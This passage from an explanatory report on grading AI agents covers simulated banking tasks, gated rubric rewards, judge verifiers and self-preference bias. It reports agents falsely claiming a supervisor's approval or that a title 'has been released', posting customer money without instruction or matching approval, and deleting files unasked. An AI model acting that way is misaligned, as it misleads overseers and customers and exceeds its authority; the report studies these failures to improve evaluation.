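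The multi-turn reward is the gated average from the billing example, rounded to four decimal places:

r = G × (P + W) / 2

Requirements that depend on an instruction from Marcus drop out of the score if he never gives it.

Four models attempted each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the four, judged the criteria. A full pass means a reward of 1.

| Model | Single-turn mean reward | Single-turn full passes | Multi-turn mean reward | Multi-turn full passes |
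|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 0.538 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 0.439 | 42.5% |

Some of the rankings change depending on whether results are summarized by mean reward or by full passes. On single-turn tasks, Gemini has a higher mean reward than Opus but fewer full passes, because it earned partial credit in 28 attempts and Opus in 4. These differences are uncertain. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Rupawalla found support only for Sol's single-turn lead over Grok on both measures and over Opus on mean reward.

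Partial credit was rare. Across both settings, 812 attempts scored 0, 658 scored 1 and only 130 (about 8%) fell in between. With so many mandatory requirements, a gated reward behaves much like one that gives credit only when every criterion is met. Training on these tasks would produce many groups of attempts whose scores differ little or not at all.

Where partial credit did occur, it could make a repeated fault look small. On an equipment financing task, Gemini averaged 0.939 but fully passed only one of eight attempts. In the other seven, it overwrote a review note and lost the statement that supporting documents were already attached for a colleague's decision. The criterion covering this had a weight of 0.07, so each of those attempts scored 0.93. Whether that is too lenient depends on how much the bank relies on such notes.

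### Right decisions and unfinished work

The judge accepted the agent's main decision in 574 of the 800 single-turn attempts, but in 173 of those 574 (30%), the agent failed to complete the required actions. Each of the four models did this between 39 and 48 times.

One of the worst tasks asked agents to establish where a customer's money had come from. Thirty of the 32 attempts identified which receipts had evidence behind them, but only one completed the task. In the inspected failures, agents confused the identifiers of a customer and a draft record, left the draft unchanged, or created follow-up requests without attaching them to the customer's case. The required actions had a weight of 0.17, so an attempt that failed only on them would have scored 0.83 without the gate.

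The agents may have been capable of the work in some of the 173 failures. In a small pilot, Rupawalla added a list of required outcomes to the instructions for another of the worst tasks. The agents completed the work item in all four runs with the list and in none of the four without it. Four runs are very few, but the result suggests that some agents stopped early because they didn't realise what else the job involved. Finding out what else is required is arguably part of the job, if the records make that possible.

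Some failures came from actions that looked reasonable individually. In 27 of 32 attempts at a task on returned payments, the agent credited a customer with amounts that already had fees deducted, then charged the same fees again. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short. The check tests the combined effect on the account, so it accepts either a net credit or a full credit followed by a separate fee, and rejects the double charge.

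### Halvorsen: a correct calculation without an instruction

In the Halvorsen task, a customer has sold a truck, and the agent must use the proceeds to settle the customer's debts. Marcus says that $48,000 has arrived, but the bill of sale includes a $1,450 credit for tyres, so the amount is $46,550. Paying off the truck loan takes $33,953.34, and interest on a separate credit line takes $2,490.75. This leaves:

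$46,550.00 − $33,953.34 − $2,490.75 = $10,105.91

The customer, Curtis, wants to keep some of this money for payroll and put the rest towards the credit line. He hasn't said how much to keep, and Marcus, who passes on his instructions, is temporarily away.

Rupawalla compares two attempts in which Grok calculated the remainder correctly. In one, Grok asked for the payroll amount, held the money until the answer came, and then put $6,000 in the operating account and $4,105.91 towards the credit line. In the other, it put all $10,105.91 in the operating account, acknowledged that Curtis had given no amount, and offered to change it later. Marcus then told Grok to leave the money there. Rupawalla calls this a fault in the simulation, because Marcus hadn't checked with Curtis, and in any case his acceptance came after the posting.

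In a constructed test, an agent guesses $6,000 before anyone has given the figure, and the guess is right. All the executable checks pass, but the judge fails the mandatory main-answer criterion, which has a weight of 0.36, because the agent had no instruction to act on. The gate therefore reduces the reward to 0. Without the gate, if everything else passed, the average would be (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82, and training would strongly reward the agent for guessing with a customer's money.

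A judge decides this gate, although a program could probably test the order of events. The simulation already tracks which instructions Marcus has delivered, so a linked check could compare when he delivered the relevant instruction with when the posting was made.

The agent also had to tell the truth about the status of the truck's title, as the billing agent must about pending work. One attempt correctly told the customer that the bank's claim on the title "is being released". Another said it "has been released", when the agent had only asked a colleague to release it. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts and passed the title criterion in four. Sol divided the money correctly in two attempts and passed the title criterion in all eight. The full-pass counts, 2 for Opus and 0 for Sol, don't show that Opus was weaker on the title and Sol on the money.

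Halvorsen also shows that a gate can give small and large violations the same score. In five attempts, Sol paid off the truck loan with the correct $33,953.34, but the approval on file was for $33,973.81. The approval covered only that exact amount, so paying $20.47 less broke the rule and the reward was 0. In another task, Gemini also scored 0 after transferring $51,800 with approval for only $43,650. Approval for the larger sum arrived three minutes later. Both agents should have waited for a matching approval, but few banks would treat the two cases as equally serious.

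### Basalt Ridge: a correct total, wrongly divided

The Basalt Ridge task asks the agent to divide a partnership's assets among Ava (40%), Ben (35%) and Cora (25%). There is $40,000 in cash and $19,000 in securities that the partners have already received. There is also $275 that a debtor still owes, which belongs to Ava. The debt isn't available as cash, but it counts towards Ava's share, so the total to divide is $59,275. Ava's cash payment is her share of that total, less what she already has:

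0.40 × $59,275 − $7,000 − $275 = $16,435

In 15 of the 32 attempts, the payments were consistent with leaving the $275 out of the total and dividing only $59,000.

| Partner | Correct payment | Payment in the 15 failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | $16,435.00 | $16,600.00 | +$165.00 |
| Ben | $13,546.25 | $13,450.00 | −$96.25 |
| Cora | $10,018.75 | $9,950.00 | −$68.75 |
| Total | $40,000.00 | $40,000.00 | $0.00 |

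A check that the agent paid out exactly $40,000 would pass all of these attempts. Bank-World instead checks each partner's payment, so the error led to a reward of 0. Gemini made this error in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, while Opus and Sol never made it.

A check on the total alone would have passed wrong work, and no combination rule could have corrected that. Similarly, in the billing task, a check that credits and refunds total $180.00 should also require that they go to Harbour Dental. Otherwise, a credit on the wrong account could pass unless another check caught it.

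### How much weight Bank-World can bear

Bank-World has one author, who has two years of experience building training data and environments for agents. He reviewed the tasks and the grading himself, and mentions input from banking practitioners only as a future plan. He keeps the environments, graders and full rollouts private to prevent models from training on them, so outsiders can't easily check whether an attempt graded as a failure was acceptable work.

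The evaluated models also helped create and run the test. Language models, including some of the four, helped develop the tasks. Grok played Marcus in every multi-turn attempt, and Sol judged every model's attempts, including its own. Opus had the highest multi-turn mean reward with Sol as judge, but Gemini led by a very small margin when Opus judged the same attempts.

The 1,600 attempts cover only 50 tasks, so the results could be quite different on another set of tasks. The 95% interval for Sol's single-turn full-pass rate of 55% runs from 39.5% to 70%. The worked cases are more useful than the rankings because Rupawalla gives the amounts and the order of events in enough detail to show why each attempt passed or failed.

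## What the judge sees and how often it is right

A combination rule uses the judge's verdicts without checking them, and some will be wrong. The information the verifier shows the judge limits which criteria the judge can rule on and greatly affects the cost of grading.

### Four kinds of judge

| What the judge reads | Steps | What it can miss | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation and final reply | A model call for each criterion, or one for the whole rubric | Actions the agent left out or misreported | Little text, so usually cheap |
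| The whole rollout, with tool calls and results | Usually a call for each criterion | How a finished file looks and behaves | Length of the log times the number of calls |
| Text from changed files and a list of file differences | A program compares and converts the files, then a model rules on each criterion | Formulas, layout, and changes made outside the files | Converting the files, and the number of calls |
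| Whatever it opens in a read-only copy of the environment | An agent opens files, runs code and queries tools until it reaches a verdict | Evidence it doesn't think to look for | Number of steps, shared among the criteria in a session |

Rollout B falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved Harbour Dental's credit. A judge that reads only the reply would probably accept the claim. A judge with the whole rollout could search the log and find no approval. A judge with file differences would see the approval records only if the billing system kept them in files that the program compares. An agent acting as judge could query the billing system.

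Dücker and colleagues at Handshake AI compared three existing verifiers with their own, Gandalf. None of the four reads only the final reply.

AutoRubric is a general grading framework. Its default prompt, given in *Autorubric* (2026), is for judging whether a submission meets a single criterion, so the judge sees whatever the user submits. In this study, the judge received the full log of each rollout but not the files. Archipelago compares the files before and after the rollout, sends changed documents to a text-extraction service, and makes a separate call for each criterion. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files itself, but follows a fixed workflow and uses its own tools instead of the environment's.

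Gandalf's judge is an agent with a terminal and a file editor, and it decides what to open for each criterion. It starts after the rollout finishes and works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, so it can't alter the work it grades. For each criterion it returns a verdict, its reasoning and the evidence it checked. If a verdict is missing or unreadable, Gandalf retries that criterion and leaves the verdict blank in the meantime. Harbor's tool instead records a 0 when a call times out.

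### BankerVerifierBench

To measure the judge's accuracy, the researchers collected human verdicts on the same work. They drew 24 tasks at random from BankerToolBench, a benchmark of junior investment bankers' work, and selected one rollout for each. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-5 each produced half the rollouts. Two practising bankers then opened the files and separately ruled on all 2,464 criteria. A senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected other mistaken verdicts. The resulting dataset is called BankerVerifierBench.

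The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. About two-thirds of the criteria were met. Two people who randomly marked criteria as met at that rate would agree about 55% of the time, so κ = (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553) ≈ 0.82, which matches the paper's figure. A value of 1 would be perfect agreement.

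The two bankers still disagreed on 7.9% of the criteria. Each time, one of them must have differed from the final label, so their average error rate was at least about 4%, which gives a human baseline for the machines' errors.

### Why the main score is F1 on unmet criteria

The final labels mark 66.3% of the criteria as met. A verifier that marked everything as met would therefore be right 66.3% of the time without finding a single fault. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues measure how well each verifier finds the unmet criteria. Precision is the share of its "unmet" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the unmet criteria that it finds. F1 combines the two:

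F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A verifier that marks everything as met scores 0, and one that marks everything as unmet scores 0.504 because its recall is perfect and about a third of its verdicts are right.

With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge's model, Gandalf missed about 115 of the 831 unmet criteria in an average pass over the dataset and wrongly failed 111 met criteria. Precision and recall were both about 0.86, and F1 was 0.864. In total, 9.2% of its verdicts were wrong, or about nine per task.

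The judge's errors could be a serious problem for strict passes, which require every criterion to pass. Gandalf wrongly failed 6.8% of the criteria that were met. If those errors were independent, flawless work on a typical rubric of 104 criteria would have less than one chance in 1,000 of a strict pass. The errors probably cluster, and flawless work may be easier to grade, which would raise that chance. Even so, with rubrics this long, a failed strict pass may reflect the judge's errors more than the agent's.

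### Two sets of tasks, two rankings

The researchers repeated the comparison on OpenClaw, an internal set of 24 personal-productivity tasks with 396 criteria. Agents in these tasks manage schedules, send messages and make bookings, so a large part of the result is a change made through a tool. The table shows all four systems with Gemini 3 Flash. Cost is the model API cost of grading all 24 tasks once.

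| System | Banking F1 | Banking errors | Banking cost | OpenClaw F1 | OpenClaw errors | OpenClaw cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.864 | 9.2% | $9.81 | 0.955 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| Archipelago | 0.852 | 10.3% | $46.73 | 0.842 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| AutoRubric | 0.80–0.85 | 11.1% | $80.92 | 0.934 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.702 | 18.5% | $53.25 | 0.827 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

AutoRubric's banking F1 is a range, calculated from its error rate and Archipelago having the best score of the three existing systems. The F1 scores for the banking and OpenClaw sets aren't directly comparable because 59.6% of the OpenClaw criteria are unmet, so a judge that marked every criterion as unmet would score 0.747 on that set.

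On the banking tasks, the difference in F1 between Archipelago and Gandalf was within the margin of error. On OpenClaw, Archipelago fell well behind AutoRubric. It wrongly failed about 80 of the 160 criteria that were met, as one would expect from a judge that often can't see whether a message was sent or a booking exists. AutoRubric could read those actions in the log. The OpenClaw tasks are closer to the work of an office agent that mostly updates records and sends messages, and the banking tasks are closer to that of one that builds workbooks.

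The costs also depend on the tasks. Banking rubrics have about 100 criteria each, and AutoRubric sends the whole log again for every criterion. The researchers stopped its run with the larger model, GPT-5.4, after one task cost $189, with about 357,000 input tokens per request. OpenClaw tasks average fewer than 17 criteria, and on these AutoRubric cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf. On the banking tasks, Gandalf grades about half a rubric in each session, so it can open a file once and use it for many criteria. Its low cost on those tasks comes largely from this sharing, which other designs could adopt.

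For training, grading cost matters relative to the cost of generating the rollouts. The 24 banking rollouts cost $14.36 to generate. Grading them once cost 0.7 times as much with Gandalf and 5.6 times as much with AutoRubric.

The judge's model also changes the results. With GPT-5.4-Mini, Gandalf scored 0.883 at $14.00 on the banking tasks, against Archipelago's 0.742 at $20.78. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf scored 0.892 at $49.46 and Archipelago scored 0.765 at $144.64. Gandalf scored almost the same with Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.866) as with Gemini 3 Flash, although Gemini 3.1 Pro cost more than four times as much.

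Two judges with similar F1 can also make different mistakes. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf had an F1 of 0.864 and passed unmet criteria about as often as it failed met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, its F1 was 0.849, which is not clearly different, but it made about 92 fewer wrong passes and 155 more wrong failures each time it graded the dataset. Sol would be safer for a criterion about unapproved payments, but if that criterion were mandatory, each wrong failure would reduce the whole reward to zero.

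### Which criteria the judges get wrong

The researchers also identified nine capabilities a verifier needs. A language model labelled the skills needed to check each criterion in an earlier version of the rubrics, and the researchers clustered and merged the labels into the nine capabilities. The model then assigned the final 2,464 criteria to them. The table gives each system's error rate on the banking tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash.

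| What the verifier must do | Criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a derived figure | 522 | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Inspect appearance and style | 406 | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| Compare a figure with the brief or source | 399 | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Confirm that required parts exist | 322 | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
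| Trace a value across sheets or files | 227 | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Check labels and headings | 223 | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Check disclosures and written argument | 129 | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Check dates and the order of periods | 123 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Check accounting conventions | 113 | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |

Judges were most accurate when the criterion named something definite to find, such as a figure or a section, and least accurate on appearance and on tracing values between files. Opening the files seems to have helped little with either. AutoRubric never saw the finished slides, yet it made only slightly more errors about their appearance than Gandalf, which did see them. Perhaps the formatting commands in the log contained most of the relevant information, or perhaps looking at the slides did little to improve Gandalf's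 judgments.

On OpenClaw, only six capabilities had enough criteria to measure, and direct access made a bigger difference. For disclosures and written statements, Gandalf's error rate was 13.6% and Archipelago's was 34.8%. These criteria often depended on what a tool had done, such as whether the agent had sent a message. For tracing linked information, the rates were 10.0% and 36.7%, although that group had only 20 criteria.

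In the billing rubric, the criterion about a usable layout most closely matches the appearance group. A judge may get it wrong about one time in six, but its low weight of 1 limits the effect on the score.

### Guidance and extra tools brought no clear gain

Dücker and colleagues drew three design principles from the nine capabilities. The judge should choose its own steps, work in the agent's environment, and receive written guidance on the field's conventions. They tested the guidance and part of the second principle by switching two features on and off. One was a guidance document on banking conventions, written once for all 24 tasks. The other was read-only tools for looking up source data, such as market prices and company filings.

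| Lookup tools | Guidance | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.877 | $25.11 |
| Yes | No | 0.881 | $24.93 |
| No | Yes | 0.873 | $22.17 |
| No | No | 0.877 | $24.81 |

The scores differ by at most 0.008, and no effect on F1 was distinguishable from zero. But guidance made the judge mark criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, which raised recall and lowered precision by similar amounts.

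The researchers suggest that the extra information was redundant. The agents had already copied the market data and filings they retrieved into their working folders, where the judge could read them. Many criteria also stated the expected value. Guidance may matter more for criteria that leave a convention unstated, but the simplest fix is to write the answer into the criterion.

All four versions could open the files, so this experiment doesn't show how much that ability contributes. A comparison with RewardKit, Harbor's grading tool, gives some indirect evidence. RewardKit was written separately but inspects the files in the same way as Gandalf, using an agent inside the environment. With the same four models, its F1 was within 0.012 of Gandalf's each time, and it cost 24% to 44% less. Adding guidance and further evidence to RewardKit made no clear difference.

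Gandalf's developers ran the comparison themselves. They used 24 tasks in each domain, with a single rollout for each banking task. The three existing systems used their own prompts without the banking guidance, although the null result suggests this didn't hurt them much. Outsiders can repeat the banking experiments, whose dataset is public, but not the OpenClaw ones.

### Grading criteria singly or in batches

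A judge that grades the whole rubric at once may score one criterion higher because the work did well on an earlier one. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and it is the usual argument for grading each criterion separately. The main argument for grading them together is that it costs less.

Dücker and colleagues varied the number of criteria that Gandalf graded in one session. With 64 criteria, F1 was 0.858 and a pass cost $9.87. With 16, F1 was 0.880 and a pass cost $25.72. With 4, F1 was 0.870 and a pass cost $71.85, nearly three times as much as with 16. Smaller batches seem to help up to a point, though the differences in F1 are small.

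Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, also compared the two methods. They had three inexpensive language models judge 5,003 criteria, mostly on chat replies, dialogues and student essays, first one at a time and then a whole rubric at a time. The choice of method affected individual scores but none of the main conclusions. For a rubric as short as the billing one, a single session should be fine, perhaps with a separate call for the mandatory criterion because an error there is much more serious.

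In the same paper, text-only judging of the whole set, one criterion at a time, cost roughly $2, $4 and $20 with the three models. Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no explanation, cost about six cents and was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of 27 comparisons. Like any other text-only judge, Jev would have trouble with a false claim about approval, because it reads only the text it receives.

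### Why agreement between judges isn't accuracy

Bank-World, the set of 50 simulated banking tasks, has no published human labels for its attempts. Instead, Rupawalla had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade all the attempts that GPT-6.1 Sol had judged. The two models agreed on 97.0% of the model-graded criteria in single-turn attempts (κ = 0.863) and 96.4% in multi-turn attempts (κ = 0.884). They agreed on whether an attempt fully passed for 97.8% of single-turn attempts and 98.6% of multi-turn attempts.

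These figures say less about accuracy than they appear to. When two judges disagree on a met-or-unmet verdict, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are their error rates, d is how often they disagree and b is how often both are wrong, then:

e₁ + e₂ = d + 2b

The two judges disagree on 3.0% of the criteria (d) for the single-turn tasks. If they never made the same mistake, their error rates would add up to 3.0%. If both were wrong on another 10% of the criteria (b), their error rates would add up to 23%, and they would still agree 97.0% of the time. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but doesn't measure shared mistakes, so estimating b requires comparing the judges' verdicts with correct labels.

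The two judges in Bank-World probably made some of the same mistakes, because both received the same prepared packets of evidence and neither could query the bank. If a packet lacked the decisive line, both would have missed it. In 97.5% of the multi-turn attempts, the packets contained tool calls or results that had been shortened to save space, and one packet left out the contents of every tool result. Rupawalla didn't measure how this affected the verdicts and says that agreement between the judges doesn't establish that a grade is correct.

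Judges from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, even with complete evidence. Rao and Callison-Burch looked at the answers that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about half the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors. On criteria rated on a scale, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters in all seven datasets. Part of this may reflect rating habits that nobody had explained to the judges, and the criteria were not about agents in business software. The results are still a reason to be cautious about using a second model as an independent check.

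The researchers tried a common method in which a cheap judge passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one. Even with the best possible threshold for passing cases on, the method beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points when it started with Jev. It saved money, but the second judge was usually wrong on the same cases as the first.

Small disagreements between judges can change a ranking when a gate magnifies them. Sol and Opus differed on only 3.6% of the multi-turn criteria, but Gemini's mean reward was 0.510 with Sol as the judge and 0.571 with Opus, which moved it from second place to first.

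A judge's verdicts can also change when it grades the same attempt again. When Opus graded 64 attempts twice from identical evidence, 98.0% of its verdicts stayed the same, and the reward changed for two attempts. Repeating a grade is a useful test of consistency, but it doesn't reveal errors the judge makes every time, such as always accepting a false claim.

### When a model judges its own work

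Developers often use the same model, or one from the same family, as both agent and judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether this skews rubric grading. Twelve models judged their own outputs and one another's. In two of the benchmarks, programs supplied the correct verdicts, so a pass that contradicted them was clearly an error.

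The researchers took only the criteria that an output had failed and counted how often the judge passed them anyway. Their measure of self-preference is:

wrong-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average wrong-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a coding benchmark, most judges had ratios significantly above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge there, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its large ratio compares two small error rates. A judge can therefore be accurate overall and still have a strong bias.

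One possible explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When the researchers compared only outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions checked by a program, most ratios were slightly above 1, and only two were statistically significant.

On HealthBench's medical conversations, where many criteria require judgment, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. One small Gemma model scored its own nearly 11 points higher. The Llama models showed no such bias. Criteria that describe faults were more prone to the bias than those that describe good qualities, and criteria about communication were more prone to it than those about accuracy.

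A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. Self-preference was slightly higher when judges graded one criterion at a time than when they graded all the criteria together, which is a small point in favour of grading in batches.

Bank-World is open to the same concern because both judges were also among the models tested, but its multi-turn results don't show an obvious bias. Replacing Sol with Opus as judge raised Opus's mean reward by 0.028, which is also the average change across the four models. Sol's reward was lower when it judged itself (0.439) than when Opus judged it (0.465). Rupawalla doesn't claim to have isolated self-preference, and four models are too few to rule it out.

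### Whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent

Dücker and colleagues did not train any agents with their verifiers, so their results don't show whether Gandalf's higher F1 would lead to better agents.

In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models for medical and scientific question answering on rewards from different judges, and measured how accurate the judges' verdicts were. They compared having the judge mark each criterion true or false with having it rate each one from 0 to 10. With the stronger of two judges, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings examined, yet the model trained on the ratings had the higher average score in seven of eight comparisons.

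This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties, and GRPO can't reinforce one answer over another when both have the same score. A slightly less accurate judge can be more useful if it separates better answers from worse ones.

Asking the judge for its verdict before its explanation produced the best trained model in 12 of 16 settings. Judges are usually asked to explain first, but a weak judge's mistaken explanation may lead it to a mistaken verdict.

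Most of these gains were small, and the models trained in these two comparisons had fewer than 2 billion parameters. The "correct" verdicts came from a majority vote of three stronger language models, so any errors they shared would count as correct. The experiments involved no tools or company records. A 0-to-10 rating might help with the explanation of Harbour Dental's bill, but not with the yes-or-no question of approval.

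## Grading spreadsheets, reports and other files

Unlike an email that explains a bill, a workbook stays in use after the recipient first reads it. Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to add September's orders to a monthly sales workbook and write a one-page summary. The workbook has a sheet of orders, a sheet of regional totals and an overview sheet with a chart. The agent can get every total right and still return a file that becomes incorrect as soon as an order changes.

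### What makes a file hard to grade

Agents sometimes do the arithmetic in a script and type the answers into the cells. For example, the northern region's sales total may correctly read $48,200, but the cell contains a plain number instead of a formula. If a customer then increases an order by $1,800, the total stays at $48,200 when it should become $50,000.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent running on GPT-5.4 that had to build an Excel model of Datadog buying PagerDuty, with three ways of paying for the deal. The agent did the calculations in Python and wrote fixed values into the workbook. It had written a helper function for inserting formulas but never called it. If a banker had changed the purchase price, nothing would have updated. The workbook scored 22 out of 100.

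Programs that check spreadsheets can also make mistakes. Openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files, writes formulas without calculating them, so a checking program that reads the results straight afterwards gets blanks or out-of-date values. The checking program first has to recalculate the workbook in a spreadsheet program such as LibreOffice. Converting the workbook to text can keep the values but lose the formulas.

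Parts of a deliverable can also be inconsistent with each other. In one of the bankers' workbooks, a company's assets came to $162,861 million and its liabilities and equity to $161,059 million, because the agent had left out $1,802 million of minority interest. A slide deck gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next. The first figure covered the last twelve months and the second was labeled 2025, so a check for conflicts has to confirm that both figures cover the same period.

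A chart can mislead even when its data is right. Suppose sales rose from $182,700 in August to $186,400 in September, or about 2%. If the chart's vertical axis starts at $180,000, September's bar is more than twice as tall as August's.

Finally, an agent can damage something the user wanted to keep. It might drop the manager's notes or replace an editable table with a picture of it. Occasionally it deletes a whole file. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports deletions in 36 of 30,720 attempts at tasks that didn't require any.

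### A rubric for the sales workbook

A short rubric for the sales task might look like this. Negative points are penalties, and failing the gate sets the score to zero.

| Criterion | Points | How to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| The workbook opens and remains editable | Gate | Code |
| September's total is $186,400 on both the regional and overview sheets | 3 | Code, after recalculating |
| Totals update when an order changes | 5 | Code raises one order by $1,000 in a copy and recalculates |
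| The chart includes September | 3 | Code reads the chart's source range |
| The chart is legible and doesn't exaggerate the rise | 1 | Rendered image, which a judge inspects |
| Every figure in the summary matches the workbook | 3 | A judge lists the figures and code compares them |
| The summary attributes the rise to one large hospital order | 5 | Judge |
| The manager's notes are missing or altered | −3 | Code, against the original file |
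| Figures for earlier months have changed | −5 | Code, against the original file |

Changing an order is a better test than looking for an equals sign, because a cell containing "=48200" is technically a formula. The comparison with the original should cover cell values, formulas and notes rather than the raw file, because saving a workbook in a different program changes many internal details the manager will never notice.

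Code can read where a chart's axis starts, but overlapping labels are easier to see in an image. The chart's legibility is worth only 1 point, partly because judges are unreliable at assessing appearance. Judges also have trouble tracing values between files, so it makes sense to have the judge identify what each number in the summary refers to and let a program look up the right value.

### Turning the whole rubric into code

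*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades every criterion with code, partly because a benchmark's old and new scores may stop being comparable if the judge's model changes. The benchmark, from a Baidu team in July 2026, has 100 tasks adapted from real office requests, such as reformatting a paper or turning the data in an image into a table. The tasks take a person 2.32 hours on average, and most end in Word or PowerPoint files.

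To build each grader, a language model first drafts a rubric from the task, the input files and the expected deliverable. Experts remove vague criteria and add missing ones. A coding agent then translates the rubric into a program and looks for mismatches between the two, and experts inspect the program's logic. Finally, the experts grade some agents' files by hand and compare their verdicts with the program's, one criterion at a time. The repair depends on why they disagree:

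- If the program has a bug, they fix it.
- If the criterion is ambiguous, they rewrite it.
- If the experts interpreted the criterion differently, they agree on a standard.
- If the agent found another valid way to do the task, they extend the program to accept it.

Each requirement earns 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how much time and effort it would take a person. Unwanted changes lose 1, 3 or 5 points, depending on how hard they would be to repair. A file must also pass every usability check, for example that it opens and the user can edit it. If U is 1 when all these checks pass and 0 otherwise, then:

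score = U × max(0, points earned − penalties) / maximum points

The sales rubric uses the same scale, with a maximum of 20 points. An agent whose only mistake is losing the manager's notes scores 17/20 (0.85). One that types in all the totals instead of using formulas scores 15/20 (0.75), and one that returns a PDF instead of a workbook scores 0. Repair effort is a sensible measure of damage that the user notices straight away. It underestimates the harm of a typed-in total, which may take a minute to fix but could mislead the manager for months first.

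The best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.91 out of 100, followed by Qwen3.7-Plus (17.51), Kimi K2.6 (17.00), DeepSeek-V4-Pro (14.48) and MiniMax M3 (13.82). Qwen3.7-Plus overtook GLM-5.2 when Zhou and colleagues weighted tasks by the human time they required. All five models come from Chinese developers, so the results don't show how models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google would do. The human baseline was 27.79, based on the highest-scoring submission for each task, which at least two people attempted. The models were much cheaper, at $0.22 per task for Qwen3.7-Plus against $6.86 for a person.

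Zhou and colleagues say they repeated the corrections until the program's scores were "sufficiently aligned" with expert judgement, but they don't report an agreement rate. The human results suggest that the lack of an agreement rate matters. A senior expert checked every human submission and sent back any that fell short, yet even the highest-scoring human submission got zero on 29% of the tasks. The experts couldn't check every detail, so some of these files may have had serious faults. But the programs may also be rejecting work that a manager would accept. Comparing the programs with experts on files not used in the corrections would help show which explanation is right.

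Grading only with code also limits which requirements the benchmark can include. The researchers removed subjective requirements that they couldn't evaluate reliably, and rewrote others as properties a program can check. In the sales rubric, the criterion about the hospital order might become a search for the word "hospital", which would pass a summary that said the order had nothing to do with the rise.

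### Expert weights and a judge that opens the files

BankerToolBench has 100 tasks, and at least four bankers worked on each. It supplied the banking tasks for the comparison of verifiers by Dücker and colleagues. Its judge, Gandalf, opens the files itself. Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and the score is the weighted percentage of criteria met.

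The average rubric has 150 criteria. Lau and colleagues found this length necessary because different bankers noticed very different flaws in the same files. At first, rubrics for similar tasks also varied haphazardly, so the researchers gave the bankers criteria drafted by a model, templates for common types of task, and target weights for each category of criteria.

Weighted criteria can penalize typed numbers where formulas belong, but the penalty may not reflect how severe the problem is. In a task on a merger between Raytheon and General Dynamics, one critical criterion required every calculated value to be a formula, except in the sensitivity tables. The GPT-5.4 agent's workbook failed, and the judge cited a single cell containing the typed value 6592. Under this wording, one typed value loses as many points as a workbook with no formulas. Separate criteria for the most important outputs,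 such as earnings per share, would distinguish between the two.

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score at 58.1, followed by GPT-5.2 (56.1), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (53.6) and Claude Opus 4.6 (53.2). Claude Opus 4.6 led on client readiness and presentation, but most of the key values in its financial models were typed numbers rather than formulas. A grader who judged the workbooks mainly by their appearance would probably have ranked it higher.

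To find out what the scores mean in practice, the researchers had 21 bankers make 172 assessments of work by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The bankers rated none of it as ready to send without changes. A score of 80 best predicted whether a banker would say a file needed light edits at most. GPT-5.4 scored at least 80 on 16% of tasks, but met every critical criterion on only 2%.

Files that scored at least 80 were 3.35 times as likely as the others to get one of the top two ratings. Files that one banker had rated that highly were 3.68 times as likely as the others to get a top-two rating from a second banker, so the score seems to predict a banker's opinion almost as well as another banker's opinion does. However, the researchers chose the threshold using the same ratings, which probably makes the threshold look better than it is. The ratio also doesn't measure what share of the files scoring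 at least 80 the bankers would accept.

### Traps in the source documents

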